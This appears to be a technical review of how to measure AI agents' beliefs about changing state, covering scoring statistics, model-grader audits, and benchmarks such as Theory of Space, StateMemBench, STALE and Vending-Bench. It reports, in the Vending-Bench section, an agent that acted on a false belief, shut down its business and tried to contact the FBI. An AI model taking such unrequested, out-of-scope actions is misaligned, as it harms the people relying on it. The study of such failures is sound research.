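Suppose the database agent is asked 100 questions, and a mistake on any of ten of them could lose the company orders, so each of those ten counts ten times as much as an ordinary question. If the agent gets five of the ten right and 70 of the other 90, its weighted score is 120 out of 190, or 63%. The direction of an error can matter too. The agent may lose orders if it believes that a held lock is free, while the opposite mistake delays it by a few minutes.

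Evaluators should fix the weights before anyone sees the answers, because otherwise it is easy to choose weights that favour a preferred agent. Weighting also makes the score noisier. With these weights, the 100 questions are only as informative as about 33 equally weighted ones, so evaluators should also report the unweighted score.

### Why 100 answers can be worth 27

If the agent misreads one message at step 31, it may get every later question about the lock wrong. Those errors have a single cause, so they are not independent evidence about the agent. The standard adjustment is the design effect:

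$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Here $m$ is the number of questions per run, and $\rho$ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between runs. Suppose the 100 answers came from ten runs of ten questions each, and $\rho$ is 0.3. The design effect is then 3.7, so the 100 answers carry about as much information as 27 independent ones. If we treat all 100 as independent, the 95% confidence interval around the score of 75% is 67% to 83%. Adjusting for the design effect widens it to 59% to 91%.

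Even the wider interval is probably too narrow, because methods that estimate the error from the clusters tend to understate it when there are few clusters. *GYROval* (2026) cites about 50 as the usual minimum.

This correction is often large. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) applied it to DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, and the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Small correlations matter too. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), a study of errors in an agent's own memory store, measured a correlation of 0.077 between results about the same fact, which raised the number of runs needed in each group from 97 to 164.

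Questioning more copies of the agent at the same step reduces the variance of the score less than starting new runs does. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from zero to one across the questions, collecting four answers per question instead of one halves the variance, and no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds. To compare two agents, Miller recommends giving them the same questions and analysing the difference on each one. The database agent correctly answered 18 questions that the "as before" program got wrong, and got three wrong that the program answered correctly. Before any adjustment for clustering, the standard error of that 15-point lead is 4.3 points with the paired analysis and 6.5 without it.

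### Grading with a language model

Language models that grade open answers make characteristic mistakes, such as crediting a response that mentions the right answer without committing to it. In *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026), the automated grader accepted five answers in which the model said it had found nothing relevant, then gave general advice that happened to contain the reference answer. The human graders disputed these five. Similarly, a grader might give full marks to "I can't tell who holds the lock, perhaps the colleague" if the colleague does hold it.

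Graders can be too lenient or too strict. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), a test based on Brazilian entrance exams, the model grader mostly erred by accepting answers that people rejected. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of legal questions, the grader wrongly failed 10.8% of all answers and wrongly passed 0.9%. High agreement with people doesn't guarantee an accurate score, since this grader agreed with them on 88.3% of answers but would have reported a score of 62% where they gave 72%.

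To audit a grader, the researcher should draw a random sample of answers and have two people grade them without seeing the model's verdicts. The agreement between the two people shows how clear the marking rules are. The human grades also give the share of right answers that the grader passes and the share of wrong answers that it passes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses these two rates to correct the score:

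$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{\text{reported score} - \text{share of wrong answers passed}}{\text{share of right answers passed} - \text{share of wrong answers passed}}$$

Suppose a model graded the 100 answers, and the audit finds that it passes 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Correcting for these errors lowers total accuracy only from 75% to 73%, but it lowers accuracy on changed facts from 45% to 33%, because most of the wrong answers are there. If the audit checked only 40 wrong answers, of which the grader passed eight, the corrected accuracy on changed facts could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 43%.

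The calculation assumes that the grader is equally lenient about changed and unchanged facts. A stale answer was once true and appears in the transcript, so a grader that reads the transcript may accept it more readily than other wrong answers. The audit should therefore sample changed and unchanged facts separately. It should also cover each agent in a comparison, since *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming that one audit applies to every model. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) constructs an example in which the grader agrees closely with people (0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect) but favours long answers enough to hide a real improvement in a version that gives shorter answers.

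A second grader should come from a different model family. Fan and colleagues had models decide which of 36 failures on a memory test were due to stale information. Two passes by the same model agreed on 28 of them, and models from different families agreed on 25. One family attributed 64% of the failures to stale information and the other 56%, but both did so for only 44%, the figure the paper reports. In a separate sample of 12 cases, half of them chosen because the models disagreed, one person attributed one case to stale information, a second person attributed three, and the model attributed six.

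### Checking a reported score

These questions help in judging a score that someone else has published:

- What would "as before" have scored on the same questions? If the authors don't give the share of changed facts, the total can't be interpreted.
- Is there a separate accuracy for changed facts, and does it include changes made by other people or programs? An agent can do well on its own changes alone.
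- Did the authors score the answers against the hidden truth or against the reference answer?
- How did they count "don't know" and unusable answers? A low stale rate with few usable answers is not a success.
- If they report a Brier score, how did they turn words into probabilities, and what would a constant answer have scored?
- How many separate runs are behind the score? A thousand questions from five runs are still only five runs, and an interval that ignores this is too narrow.
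- Who graded the open answers, and did people check a random sample that included changed facts? A single agreement figure is not enough.
- Did the authors choose the weights, exclusions and main measure before they saw the results? If not, a small lead over another agent is weak evidence.
- Does the score measure what the agent knew, or what it did? The share of cases in which an agent has the right picture and still acts wrongly is a separate figure.

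## What tests have found when things change out of the agent's sight

Tests that score only the finished task reveal little about what the agent believed along the way. A few tests from 2025 and 2026 reveal more, either by asking the model directly what it believes or by using questions that a model with outdated beliefs will answer incorrectly. They cover objects that someone moves, facts that a user revises, deliveries in transit, and evidence that builds up over many turns.

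### Rooms rearranged after the agent has explored them

In *Theory of Space*, Zhang and colleagues put an agent in three connected rooms with four objects in each. The agent knows the names of the twelve objects but not where they are. It can turn, walk to an object it can see, and look at the 90 degrees ahead of it. It decides when it has seen enough, up to 20 steps. In the text version it reads descriptions such as "front-left, near", and in the image version it gets a picture of the same view. It then answers nine kinds of question about the layout, such as what direction one object is from another.

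Gemini 3 Pro answered 82% of the questions correctly in text and 57% with images, and GPT-5.2 answered 72% and 46%. Three people who tried ten of the layouts scored 87% in text and 96% with images. The human sample is tiny, but the gap between people and models with images is too large for the sample size to matter much.

In text, the models fell short partly because they didn't explore enough. When they read the log of a simple program that had explored the rooms thoroughly, GPT-5.2's score rose from 72% to 90% and Gemini's from 82% to 87%. GPT-5.2 left rooms half explored because it tended to head for each new door as soon as it saw one. With images, the models reached only 57% and 61% even with a thorough log, so their main problem there was understanding what they saw.

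At every step, the model also had to write a map showing the position and facing direction of each object it had seen so far. The final maps scored 80% and 81% in text, but only 32% (GPT-5.2) and 52% (Gemini) with images.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that correct entries on these maps decay as later updates overwrite them. They checked whether each entry was at least as accurate as it had been one step earlier, and positions passed about 68% of the time in text and 56% to 62% with images. These figures are weaker evidence of decay than they seem, because if a model redrew its map at every step with random errors of a constant size, about half of the entries would get worse each time even though the map as a whole would not. A better sign of decay is that GPT-5.2 placed newly seen objects with 72% accuracy in the image version, while its final map scored 42% for position. But objects that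 the agent never found also lower the final score, and placing an object on a map of three rooms is harder than placing it relative to the agent.

After the agent had explored, Zhang and colleagues secretly moved or turned four of the objects. The agent kept its history and had to explore again to find out what had changed.

| | GPT-5.2, text | Gemini 3 Pro, text | GPT-5.2, images | Gemini 3 Pro, images |
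|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for identifying moved objects | 98 | 99 | 68 | 83 |
| Score for identifying turned objects | 98 | 99 | 14 | 24 |
| Inertia of position | 13 | 6 | 35 | 14 |
| Turned objects still recorded with the old direction | 6% | 8% | 69% | 51% |
| Steps taken after seeing the last change | 0.6 | 0.2 | 6.2 | 3.2 |

The identification scores run from 0 to 100 and penalise both missed changes and false alarms. Inertia is the tendency of a revised map to stay close to the old one. If a chair moves from the west end of a room to the east end, and the agent's new map puts it only a little east of its old place, the inertia score is high because the new entry is near the old position and its error points back towards it. The score is near zero if the error points sideways, and negative if the agent puts the chair too far east. Entries count for little if they are far from the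 old position relative to the model's usual error, which Zhang and colleagues estimate from objects that did not move.

A model with no pull towards the old position would average somewhat above zero, not about zero as the researchers expect, because the formula gives more weight to random errors towards the old position than to random errors away from it. If errors follow a normal curve and objects move one and a half times the usual error, a model without inertia would score about 16. Gemini's 14 with images is therefore weak evidence of inertia, while GPT-5.2's 35 is harder to explain this way.

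The results for facing direction depend heavily on how well the model can perceive it. With images, GPT-5.2 correctly recorded the direction of a newly seen object only 34% of the time and Gemini 44%, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. A model that cannot tell which way a chair faces is unlikely to notice that it has turned and update its old entry. In text, where the direction is easy to read, both models nearly always updated the entry.

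In this test, two models from late 2025 revised a wrong picture well when they had a clear new observation and knew that their task was to find changes. By contrast, the database agent would first have to suspect that someone had taken the lock.

### Whether the map shows what the model knows

The map a model writes on request could differ from the picture it uses to answer questions. In the first of three checks for this, Zhang and colleagues gave the models the correct map, and accuracy rose to about 95% for both models in both versions. The map format therefore holds nearly all the information the questions require, so errors must come from filling it in or from the exploration.

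They then had the models write their own map before answering. This made the answers slightly worse, and they infer that a model holds information that it doesn't write down. Another explanation is that the model works out only what each question requires, as Tang and colleagues' box experiments suggest, and that small errors in a full map make its answers worse. Under either explanation, the map understates how well the model can answer.

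The accuracy of the maps correlated with success on the questions at 0.42 and 0.47 in text, and at 0.57 and 0.65 with images. Map accuracy accounts for between 17% and 42% of the variation in success, and some of this may come from layouts that are hard both to map and to answer questions about. These correlations are strong enough to use map accuracy to compare models or conditions, but a wrong entry on one map is poor evidence of why the agent got a particular question wrong.

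The models also had to pick out the places they had not yet seen from a set of marked points. Gemini scored 79 out of 100 in text and GPT-5.2 scored 65. The lower score fits GPT-5.2's tendency to stop too early, since an agent that can't identify what it has missed has no reason to go back.

### Facts that a user revises

In a long conversation, the new value of a fact may appear in only one sentence among hundreds, and the old value remains in the text. Fan and colleagues use "drift" for failures in which the relevant fact is in the model's context but the model acts on an outdated or incomplete version of it.

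They looked for drift in LongMemEval, a test with questions about long chat histories, using a version that puts every relevant session in the prompt so that wrong answers cannot be due to a search missing the evidence. DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed 36 of 306 questions. These are the same 36 failures covered in the earlier discussion of model graders. Graders from both model families classed 16 of them as drift after ruling out other explanations, such as an answer in the wrong form or bad reasoning from the current value. With so few failures, drift's share of them could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 60%. The 16 are 5% of all the questions, and human graders would probably have classed fewer as drift.

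One of the sixteen shows that drift is broader than giving a stale answer. A user discussed a 5-gallon and a 20-gallon fish tank at length, and mentioned in passing a 1-gallon tank set up for a friend's child. The user later asked how many tanks there were, including the one for the friend's child, and the model answered two, although nothing had changed. Drift accounted for 10 of the 14 failures on questions that combined several sessions, and 2 of the 8 on questions about a single updated fact. More reasoning didn't clearly help. When Fan and colleagues turned on the model's written reasoning for 50 questions, it corrected three answers and made seven correct ones wrong, a difference that chance could easily produce.

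StateMemBench is designed to control what goes wrong. Each scenario starts as a short program of events, such as a user setting a rule, changing a value, making a temporary exception or withdrawing a decision. Replaying the program gives the correct answer. The benchmark also uses simple programs that answer by a shortcut, such as giving the most recently mentioned value, the most frequent value or an old total. A scenario is a trap if at least one of these shortcut programs gets it wrong. A language model then turns the events into a conversation of about 165 or 600 turns.

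In some scenarios, a later remark seems to change a decision that still stands, so updating would be an error. These scenarios detect models that always use the newest information. The table gives the scores of DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the whole conversation in its context and with StateMem, a system of explicit state records.

| Trap | Example | Whole conversation | StateMem |
|---|---|---|---|
| A value changes after a firm commitment | A new, smaller bonus falls under a different part of the user's savings rule | 10% | 30% |
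| An input changes but nobody restates the total | A weekly order falls from 10 packs to 7, so two weeks need 14 packs and not 20 | 6% | 35% |
| A rival value comes up more often | A team keeps calling one model its workhorse after another has overtaken it | 6% | 22% |
| Several traps at once | | 9% | 27% |
| The old value still holds | | 64% | 87% |
| All 322 questions | | 15% | 36% |

The 15% does not estimate how often models go wrong in ordinary work, because Fan and colleagues selected for scenarios that mislead models. Except where the old value still holds, they kept a scenario only if a weak model gave the outdated answer in at least three of five attempts. To ensure the scenarios were solvable, they also required a strong model to find the right answer at least two times in three when it saw only the relevant sessions.

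Separate scores also help in interpreting results from the scenarios in which the old value holds. A system that searched the conversation for similar passages got all 39 of these questions right with DeepSeek but none of the 51 in which a rival value came up more often. Its perfect score probably reflects a tendency to retrieve old statements rather than good judgement about which ones still hold.

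StateMem reads each turn, records new facts, marks the facts they replace and flags others that depend on them. Marking replaced facts helped more than recording new ones. A version that only recorded facts scored 17%, barely above the 15% for the plain conversation, and marking replaced facts raised this to 30%. With Qwen-3.5-9B, a weaker model, the full system reached only 23%.

A much simpler method did better. In one call, the model lists every change relevant to the question in order, with turn numbers, ending with the current values. It then answers using rules such as "later supersedes earlier". Fan and colleagues added this method to six memory and search systems and tested it on 60 questions. With DeepSeek, it scored 68% to 75%, compared with 43% to 57% when the model instead wrote an ordinary summary of the relevant information. The sample contained more of the easier cases than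 the full test, so only the difference between the two methods is informative. On LongMemEval, whose questions were not designed as traps, listing the changes scored between 5 points lower and 5 points higher than the ordinary summary with the same model.

Fan and colleagues acknowledge that they designed StateMem to counter the same shortcuts that the test's traps target, so its lead on this test is probably larger than it would be on other tests. They also ran each configuration only once and used small and mid-sized models.

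### Changes that nobody states

Fan and colleagues state how their facts depend on each other, whereas *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a different test from StaleBench, covers changes that the user only implies. For example, a user tells an assistant that they cycle to work every day and, months later, mentions a broken leg. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but the assistant should no longer plan a bicycle commute for that week.

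There are 400 such cases, placed within up to 150,000 tokens of unrelated chat. In some, the new message concerns the same fact as the old one, as when a user who lives in Seattle later sets up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In others, such as the broken leg, a change to one fact has a knock-on effect on another. For each case, Chao and colleagues ask directly whether the old fact still holds, make a request that assumes it does ("Since the user rides a bike every day..."), and make a request that mentions neither fact, such as asking for a commuting plan. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for changes to the same fact and the second is for knock-on changes.

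| | Direct question | Request assumes the old fact | Request mentions neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92%, 69% | 30%, 14% | 71%, 55% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76%, 42% | 4%, 4% | 39%, 23% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35%, 9% | 2%, 2% | 29%, 17% |
| GPT-4o mini | 30%, 10% | 0%, 0% | 11%, 2% |
| GPT-4o mini with CUPMEM | 91%, 89% | 78%, 75% | 32%, 43% |

The wording of the request greatly affected the results. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised 92% of the direct changes when asked about them, but in most of the same cases it went along with the outdated fact when the request assumed it was still true. This is a strong reason not to build assumptions into freeze questions. The same problem could arise in ordinary work, where a user might tell the database agent, "Since the lock is free, switch the customers over now."

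Systems often failed even after retrieving the new evidence. LightMem, running on GPT-4o mini, retrieved it for 78% of the direct questions but still failed 56% of those. The problem began when it stored the new message. It retrieved the matching old memory in 61% of cases but marked only 3% of those memories as needing an update. Both versions then stayed in the store with nothing to show which was current.

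Chao and colleagues also examined attention, or how strongly a model draws on each earlier part of a text, in two Qwen models. When processing the new session, the models drew little on the old one. This suggests that they did not reconcile the two sessions while reading, and that the answer depended on which session the question directed their attention to. The evidence is only correlational, but it fits the earlier finding that models gather the facts about a box when asked about it.

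As each new message arrives, CUPMEM, the researchers' own system, identifies which older memories the message makes invalid. It raised GPT-4o mini's overall score from 9% to 68%, above Gemini's 55%. But on requests that mentioned neither fact, GPT-4o mini with CUPMEM still scored well below Gemini. *PACMI* (2026) proposes a similar system that keeps outdated memories as history, since they can still be right about the past.

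Every case contains a change, which may inflate CUPMEM's results. A fair comparison would also need cases where the old fact is still true, as in StateMemBench. Some of the correct answers are also less certain than the scoring implies. In one example, a user who had settled in Portland later finds a scorpion indoors, driven in by dry heat, and the model is expected to conclude that the user no longer lives there. But the user could be travelling, so the best answer would be "probably not in Portland at the moment".

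### Deliveries that have not arrived

Some facts change on a schedule while the agent is doing something else. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), the agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine. It orders stock by email, the goods arrive a few days later, and it receives another email announcing the delivery.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with $2,218 on average over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But in its shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, it believed that its orders had arrived, even though the lack of an arrival email each morning was evidence that they were still on their way. It told a helper agent to stock the machine with the missing goods and took the resulting errors for a system failure. It then announced that the business was closing, and when the $2 daily fee continued, it tried to contact the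 FBI.

This is a single run of a model that is now old. Backlund and Petersson found the false belief by reading the transcript and didn't count how many other runs contained one. At least one run of every model went wrong, and they list misread delivery schedules and forgotten orders among the reasons. Asking a fork of the agent each morning which orders had arrived would show when such a belief began and how long it lasted.

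Later tests use longer tasks and newer models but have not settled whether this mistake persists. Vending-Bench 2 extends the original to a simulated year. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) had five models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, run 20 vending machines for 180 days. Four did worse than a program that managed stock by fixed rules. Deliveries take three days, but a daily report lists what is in transit, so the agent doesn't have to keep track of it itself.

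In this simulation, the agent can't see how much customers want to buy, including the sales it loses when a machine is empty. A product that sells out on Monday morning may look unpopular in the week's figures. Shi and colleagues report that agents struggled to manage their stock commitments and turn feedback into better policies, which may partly reflect a wrong picture of demand. But they score the agents on final assets, which also depend on prices, visits and luck. Deb and Krishnan's supply-chain simulation gives more direct evidence of what the agent believes, because the agent has to explain each order in writing.

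### Evidence that builds up over many turns

A single observation often settles little, and the agent has to combine many of them. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, tested this with a biased coin. The model sees 100 flips, one per turn, and after each one they ask it to predict the next. They take the probability it gives to "heads" as its estimate of the coin's bias. If every bias is equally likely at the start, the correct estimate after $t$ flips with $h$ heads is

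$$\frac{1 + h}{2 + t}$$

After six heads in eight flips, for instance, the correct estimate of the chance of heads is 70%. The models' estimates usually moved in the right direction, but those of the smaller models stayed too close to 50%, while those of the larger ones often went too far towards 0% or 100%. Ilanyan and Jain's poker study also found that a model from one of the same families made updates that were too large.

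The question format may account for part of the overshoot. Someone who believes that a coin lands heads 70% of the time should predict heads on every flip. A model that puts 95% on the word "heads" may therefore be giving its best guess rather than its estimate of the coin's bias. Asking for the percentage directly would distinguish a best guess from an estimate.

In another task, the model sees one user's ratings of 50 films, works out which of four types of user this is, and predicts the user's rating of another film. Samanta and colleagues measured the distance between the model's probabilities and the correct ones, from 0 for a perfect match to 100 for the worst possible. Between the smallest Llama model and the largest, the distance fell from 61 to 45 for the type of user but rose from 28 to 53 for the predicted rating. The researchers conclude that models can infer something hidden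 without using it well in a prediction. The same doubt applies here, because a model that puts nearly all its probability on the most likely rating will be far from a correct answer that spreads probability over several ratings. Some distance was also unavoidable, because the correct answers use more detailed information about the user types than the models received.

Taking part in a conversation can also make a model's picture less accurate. In a medical task, models judged a case's urgency either by reading the symptoms one at a time or by talking to a simulated patient who reported the same symptoms accurately. Five of the seven models gave the correct urgency level a probability 5 to 17 percentage points lower after talking to the patient than after reading the symptoms. The two largest models showed no clear difference.

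All seven models come from the older Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families and have 3 to 70 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about current agents. The hidden facts also stay fixed. A model that gives every flip equal weight does well when the coin stays the same, but would adjust slowly if someone swapped the coin halfway through.

### How far the results agree

The results fit together best if accuracy depends mainly on how directly the evidence shows the current state. In the text rooms, the agent could look at an object and read its new position, and it found about 98% of the changes. Accuracy was much lower when the new value was somewhere in a long conversation, and for most models it was lower still when they had to infer one change from another. This comparison is rough, since the tests used different models and Fan and colleagues deliberately selected their hardest cases.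 But within Chao and colleagues' test, nearly every system was also less accurate on knock-on changes than on direct ones.

Both conversation tests also found that a model may not use new evidence even when it is in the context or has been retrieved. Both found large gains from marking which older facts a new one replaces, but in each case the researchers were testing their own system on their own questions. Systems that only stored and retrieved memories did little better than a plain model, and sometimes did worse.

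The claim that an agent's picture of unobserved state becomes less accurate over time has less support. The strongest evidence comes from tests with images, where models often misread what they saw in the first place. In the text tests, the results for position could partly reflect random variation between maps. The evidence that models overreact to what they see comes from older models and from questions that may invite a best guess.

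The conversation tests also differ from agent work because the model could not check anything and had to work out the current state from what the user had said. The database agent, by contrast, could read the lock again. A poor score in these tests therefore shows how an agent might form a wrong picture, but not whether it would check that picture before acting on it.

### What compaction loses

Chen and colleagues found that success fell to 57% after compaction. Some of that drop came from facts the summary lost, and some from facts the agent had but used badly. Freeze questions before and after compaction could separate the two causes, but only alongside a comparison run without compaction. The agents in the rooms made errors about objects they had already seen even with their whole history available, so compaction doesn't necessarily cause every error that follows it.

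Fan and colleagues had a model write a 250-word summary of a conversation without knowing the question. With this summary, accuracy was lower than with the memory systems alone on both StateMemBench and LongMemEval, and outdated answers were more common than under any other condition. The list of changes that did so well was also limited to 250 words, but the model wrote it after seeing the question. This difference may help explain why summaries fail. An agent that compacts its transcript has the same disadvantage as the summary writer, because it can't know which facts it will need 50 steps later.

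In a comparison of StateMem's parts, extracting facts alone added little, while recording which facts had been replaced added a lot. This suggests that a summary should show whether a fact might be out of date. For the database agent, "lock free at step 10, not checked since" would be a better entry than "lock free".

Dropping old messages may be less harmful than it sounds, but the evidence is thin. In Vending-Bench, the agent sees only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history. Backlund and Petersson found no clear relation between when this window filled and when runs went wrong, and concluded that memory limits were not the cause. However, once the window is full, the agent keeps losing its oldest messages, so a lost message could cause a failure at any later point. The agent could also save notes outside the window. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote long daily summaries covering sales and stock,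 but never read them back.

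## Telling a wrong picture from a wrong decision

An agent that deletes the only complete copy of a database may have believed the backup was up to date, or it may have known that it wasn't. More frequent checks could correct the false belief, but they wouldn't help an agent that already knew. Acting wrongly despite a correct picture is called the knowing-doing gap. Deb and Krishnan trace it to earlier work on bandit tasks, in which a model repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. In that work, models gave a correct rationale for 87% of their decisions, yet tended to pick whichever option had given the best rewards so far.

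The tests with rearranged rooms and revised facts measured agents' pictures but rarely what agents did with them. To find out whether a wrong action came from a wrong picture, a researcher has to measure the picture and the action at the same step.

### Crossing facts with actions

Forking the agent makes it simple to tell a wrong picture from a wrong decision. Some copies each answer one freeze question, and another copy chooses the next action. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li and colleagues sort the results into four combinations, by whether the model answered every factual question correctly and whether it chose a correct action. The table shows these combinations for a database agent that should not overwrite anything yet because a colleague holds the lock.

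| Facts asked about | Action | Example | What the combination does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| All right | Right | The agent answers "the colleague has the lock" and waits | That it waited because of the lock |
| All right | Wrong | The agent answers "the colleague has the lock" and overwrites the data | That only the decision was at fault, since the agent may be wrong about something nobody asked |
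| Some wrong | Right | The agent answers "the lock is free" and waits | That it was lucky, since it may have had another good reason to wait |
| Some wrong | Wrong | The agent answers "the lock is free" and overwrites the data | That the false belief caused the action |

The last row is easy to overinterpret. An agent that ignores locks would overwrite the data whatever it believed, so correcting its belief would not change what it does.

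The results also depend on the standard for a correct action. Li and colleagues count an action as correct if it is the best one given what the agent has seen, so they judge it against the reference answer rather than the hidden truth. By that standard, an agent that reads that the lock is free and immediately overwrites the data has decided correctly, even if a colleague took the lock a second before the write.

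### Whether the questions cover the decision

A wrong action after correct answers points to a bad decision only if the answers contain what the decision requires. Suppose the researcher asks the database agent whether the backup finished and who holds the lock, and the correct answers in two runs are the same, "yes" and "nobody". The agent should still keep the old copy in the run where the user has asked it to do so until Friday, and delete it in the run where the user wants the disk space back today.

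The right action differs between the two runs, so the two answers aren't enough to determine it. If the agent deletes the copy in the Friday run, it may have decided badly, or a compaction may have removed the user's request from its context. Adding the question "May the agent delete the old copy today?" would distinguish these explanations.

Li and colleagues turn this into a test of the questions, which a researcher can run without any model. Take a group of states, $S$, that have the same goal and rules and the same correct answers to every question. Let $G(s)$ be the set of acceptable actions in state $s$. The questions are sufficient for that group if

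$$\bigcap_{s \in S} G(s) \neq \emptyset$$

The states in the group must all share at least one acceptable action. Comparing the states two at a time isn't enough to check this. If the acceptable actions are "wait" or "ask" in one state, "ask" or "proceed" in another, and "wait" or "proceed" in a third, every pair of states shares an action, but no action is acceptable in all three.

In a small simulated world, a program can check every possible state to determine whether the questions are sufficient. On a real company's servers, the researcher can only look for counterexamples, and finding none doesn't prove that the questions are sufficient. Even if they are, this means only that the agent could have worked out the right action from those facts, not that it used them.

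### Most errors followed correct answers

Li and colleagues asked the model for both facts and a next action in 19,663 states from simulated households, grid worlds, text games, customer service, coding and other tasks. The factual questions included where the agent was, what it was holding and whether its last action had worked. The model answered each question separately.

Seventeen of the eighteen systems choose from a list of options in a single pass, without writing out any reasoning. Companies sell these systems as a fast, cheap way to pick an agent's next step. The eighteenth, OpenAI's GPT-6.1, reasons before answering and served as a reference. For the six most accurate systems, including GPT-6.1, 73% to 85% of wrong actions occurred in states where the system had answered every factual question correctly. The table compares GPT-6.1 with JEV, a commercial single-pass system.

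| Share of states | GPT-6.1 | JEV |
|---|---|---|
| Facts right, action right | 84.4% | 66.0% |
| Facts right, action wrong | 9.9% | 17.3% |
| A fact wrong, action right | 4.0% | 10.4% |
| A fact wrong, action wrong | 1.7% | 6.4% |

Li and colleagues describe errors that follow correct answers as characteristic of strong models. The share of such errors rises with a system's accuracy, in large part because a more accurate system answers correctly in more states. GPT-6.1 got every fact right in 94% of states, so if its wrong actions had nothing to do with its wrong facts, 94% of them would fall in those states. The actual figure is 85%, because GPT-6.1 chose wrongly in about 10% of the states where it had the facts right and 30% of those where it didn't. For JEV the rates were 21% and 38%.

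Correcting every wrong fact would have prevented few errors. If GPT-6.1 and JEV had chosen as well in every state as they did when they had the facts right, GPT-6.1's error rate would have fallen from 11.6% to 10.5%, and JEV's from 23.7% to 20.8%. These estimates cover only the facts that Li and colleagues asked about.

When Li and colleagues played out the choices in the simulators, many of the actions scored as wrong that GPT-6.1 had chosen after correct answers turned out to be as good as the listed ones: 34% in the household simulator, 64% in the grid world and 96% in the text game. In customer service, the listed actions came from successful past runs. Where the listed action was to go ahead, GPT-6.1 replied to the user instead in 16.7% of cases and looked something up again first in 5.3%. The scoring counted both as errors, though an agent may be right to check again before changing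 a customer's booking.

The errors also cluster. The fourteen fast systems that chose correctly more than half the time all chose wrongly in the same 141 states, despite getting every fact right. We would expect no such states by chance. GPT-6.1 chose correctly in only 40% of the 141. The decision in these states may be hard, it may depend on a fact that nobody asked about, or the answer key may be wrong.

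Errors that followed a wrong fact tended to do more damage. In the text game, 20% of the fast systems' wrong actions after a misread fact made the task impossible to finish, compared with 6% of those after a correct answer. In the grid world, the corresponding figures for wrong actions that added at least two steps were 58% and 44%. The household simulator showed no such pattern, but almost every mistake there can be undone. A count of errors can therefore understate how much wrong pictures matter for an agent that can take irreversible actions, such as deleting things.

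### When the answers determine the action

To remove the doubt about missing questions, Li and colleagues built 1,200 states in which the facts determine the correct action. Each state has four rules in order of priority, and the agent must follow the first one that applies, or a default if none does. One of the two settings is a shop's refund policy. The history establishes eight facts, four that matter to the rules and four distractions.

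JEV answered the factual questions almost perfectly. It chose the right action every time when given only a list of the facts, but in only 79% of states when it had to work from the history. In half of its errors, it skipped a rule that applied and used a later one, and in most of the rest it acted on a distraction. Adding the relevant facts to the history raised its accuracy to 97%, while adding the same number of irrelevant facts lowered it to 75%.

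Li and colleagues found that adding JEV's own answers to the history worked nearly as well as adding the correct ones. Accuracy again rose to 97%, and a short program that applied the rules to JEV's answers reached 99.6%. So JEV could find each fact when a question pointed to it, but often didn't combine the facts when it had to choose. Judged by a freeze question, such a model would seem to have the right picture, although that picture may have existed only in the copies that answered.

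GPT-6.1, by contrast, had usually misread the state when it chose the wrong action. It chose correctly in 93% of the states, and in 60 of its 86 errors it had at least one of the four relevant facts wrong. In the other 26, about 30% of its errors, it had all four right, whereas 85% of its errors in the main test followed correct answers. Adding its own answers to the history didn't help, because they repeated the misreadings. The sample is small and the states are artificial, but this is the only part of the study where the questions determine the action, so a wrong action after correct answers must be a failure to use them.

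Li and colleagues changed one field in a customer's record so that the company's policy required a different action. JEV and three other fast systems answered every factual question about the changed records correctly, yet they changed their action in only 22% to 57% of cases. In the household tasks, JEV mostly lacked a plan. Listing all the facts needed for the decision raised its accuracy by 5 percentage points, while stating the next subgoal, such as "take the cup to the sink", raised it by 16. Neither helped GPT-6.1 much, since it was already right 95% of the time.

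### What a wrong decision costs

The two-by-two table treats every error alike and every belief as either right or wrong. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, measure instead how much value an action is expected to lose, and split the loss into two parts:

$$\text{expected loss} = \underbrace{V_{\text{best}} - V_{\text{taken}}}_{\text{belief-action gap}} + \underbrace{V_{\text{known}} - V_{\text{best}}}_{\text{value of knowing the state}}$$

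All three values are averages over the states the agent considers possible, weighted by their probabilities. $V_{\text{taken}}$ is the value of the action it took, $V_{\text{best}}$ is the value of the best single action it could have taken without knowing more, and $V_{\text{known}}$ is the value it could expect if it learned the true state before choosing.

Suppose the database agent gains 10 points if it goes ahead while the lock is free, loses 100 if it goes ahead while the colleague holds the lock, and gets 0 if it waits. An agent that believes the lock is free with probability 0.36 has an expected score of 0.36 × 10 − 0.64 × 100, or −60.4 points, if it goes ahead. Waiting would score 0, so if the agent goes ahead anyway, the belief-action gap is 60.4 points. Knowing the lock's status would be worth another 3.6 points, because the agent could then go ahead whenever the lock was free.

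An agent that is wrongly 95% sure the lock is free can expect 4.5 points from going ahead, which is better than waiting. Its decision is sensible given its picture, so its belief-action gap is zero. Its action is still just as dangerous as that of the agent at 36%, which had the right picture but ignored it.

To use this method, researchers need the agent's probabilities and a value for every outcome. Okcu and colleagues estimate one small model's probabilities from its internal activity and its values from its choices. Deb and Krishnan use a simulated company, where every outcome has a monetary value.

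### Correct diagnoses and expensive orders

In STOCKTAKE, Deb and Krishnan's supply-chain simulation, six hidden processes affect the agent's costs: customer demand, the health of its cheapest supplier, freight prices, port congestion, product quality and the state of a shipping canal. The agent sees only a weekly report of their symptoms. Some symptoms are noisy, the supplier's scorecard always overstates its health, and a false alarm at the canal looks exactly like the first week of a real closure. A random seed fixes all 26 weeks of events in advance, so agents given the same seed face the same events whatever they order.

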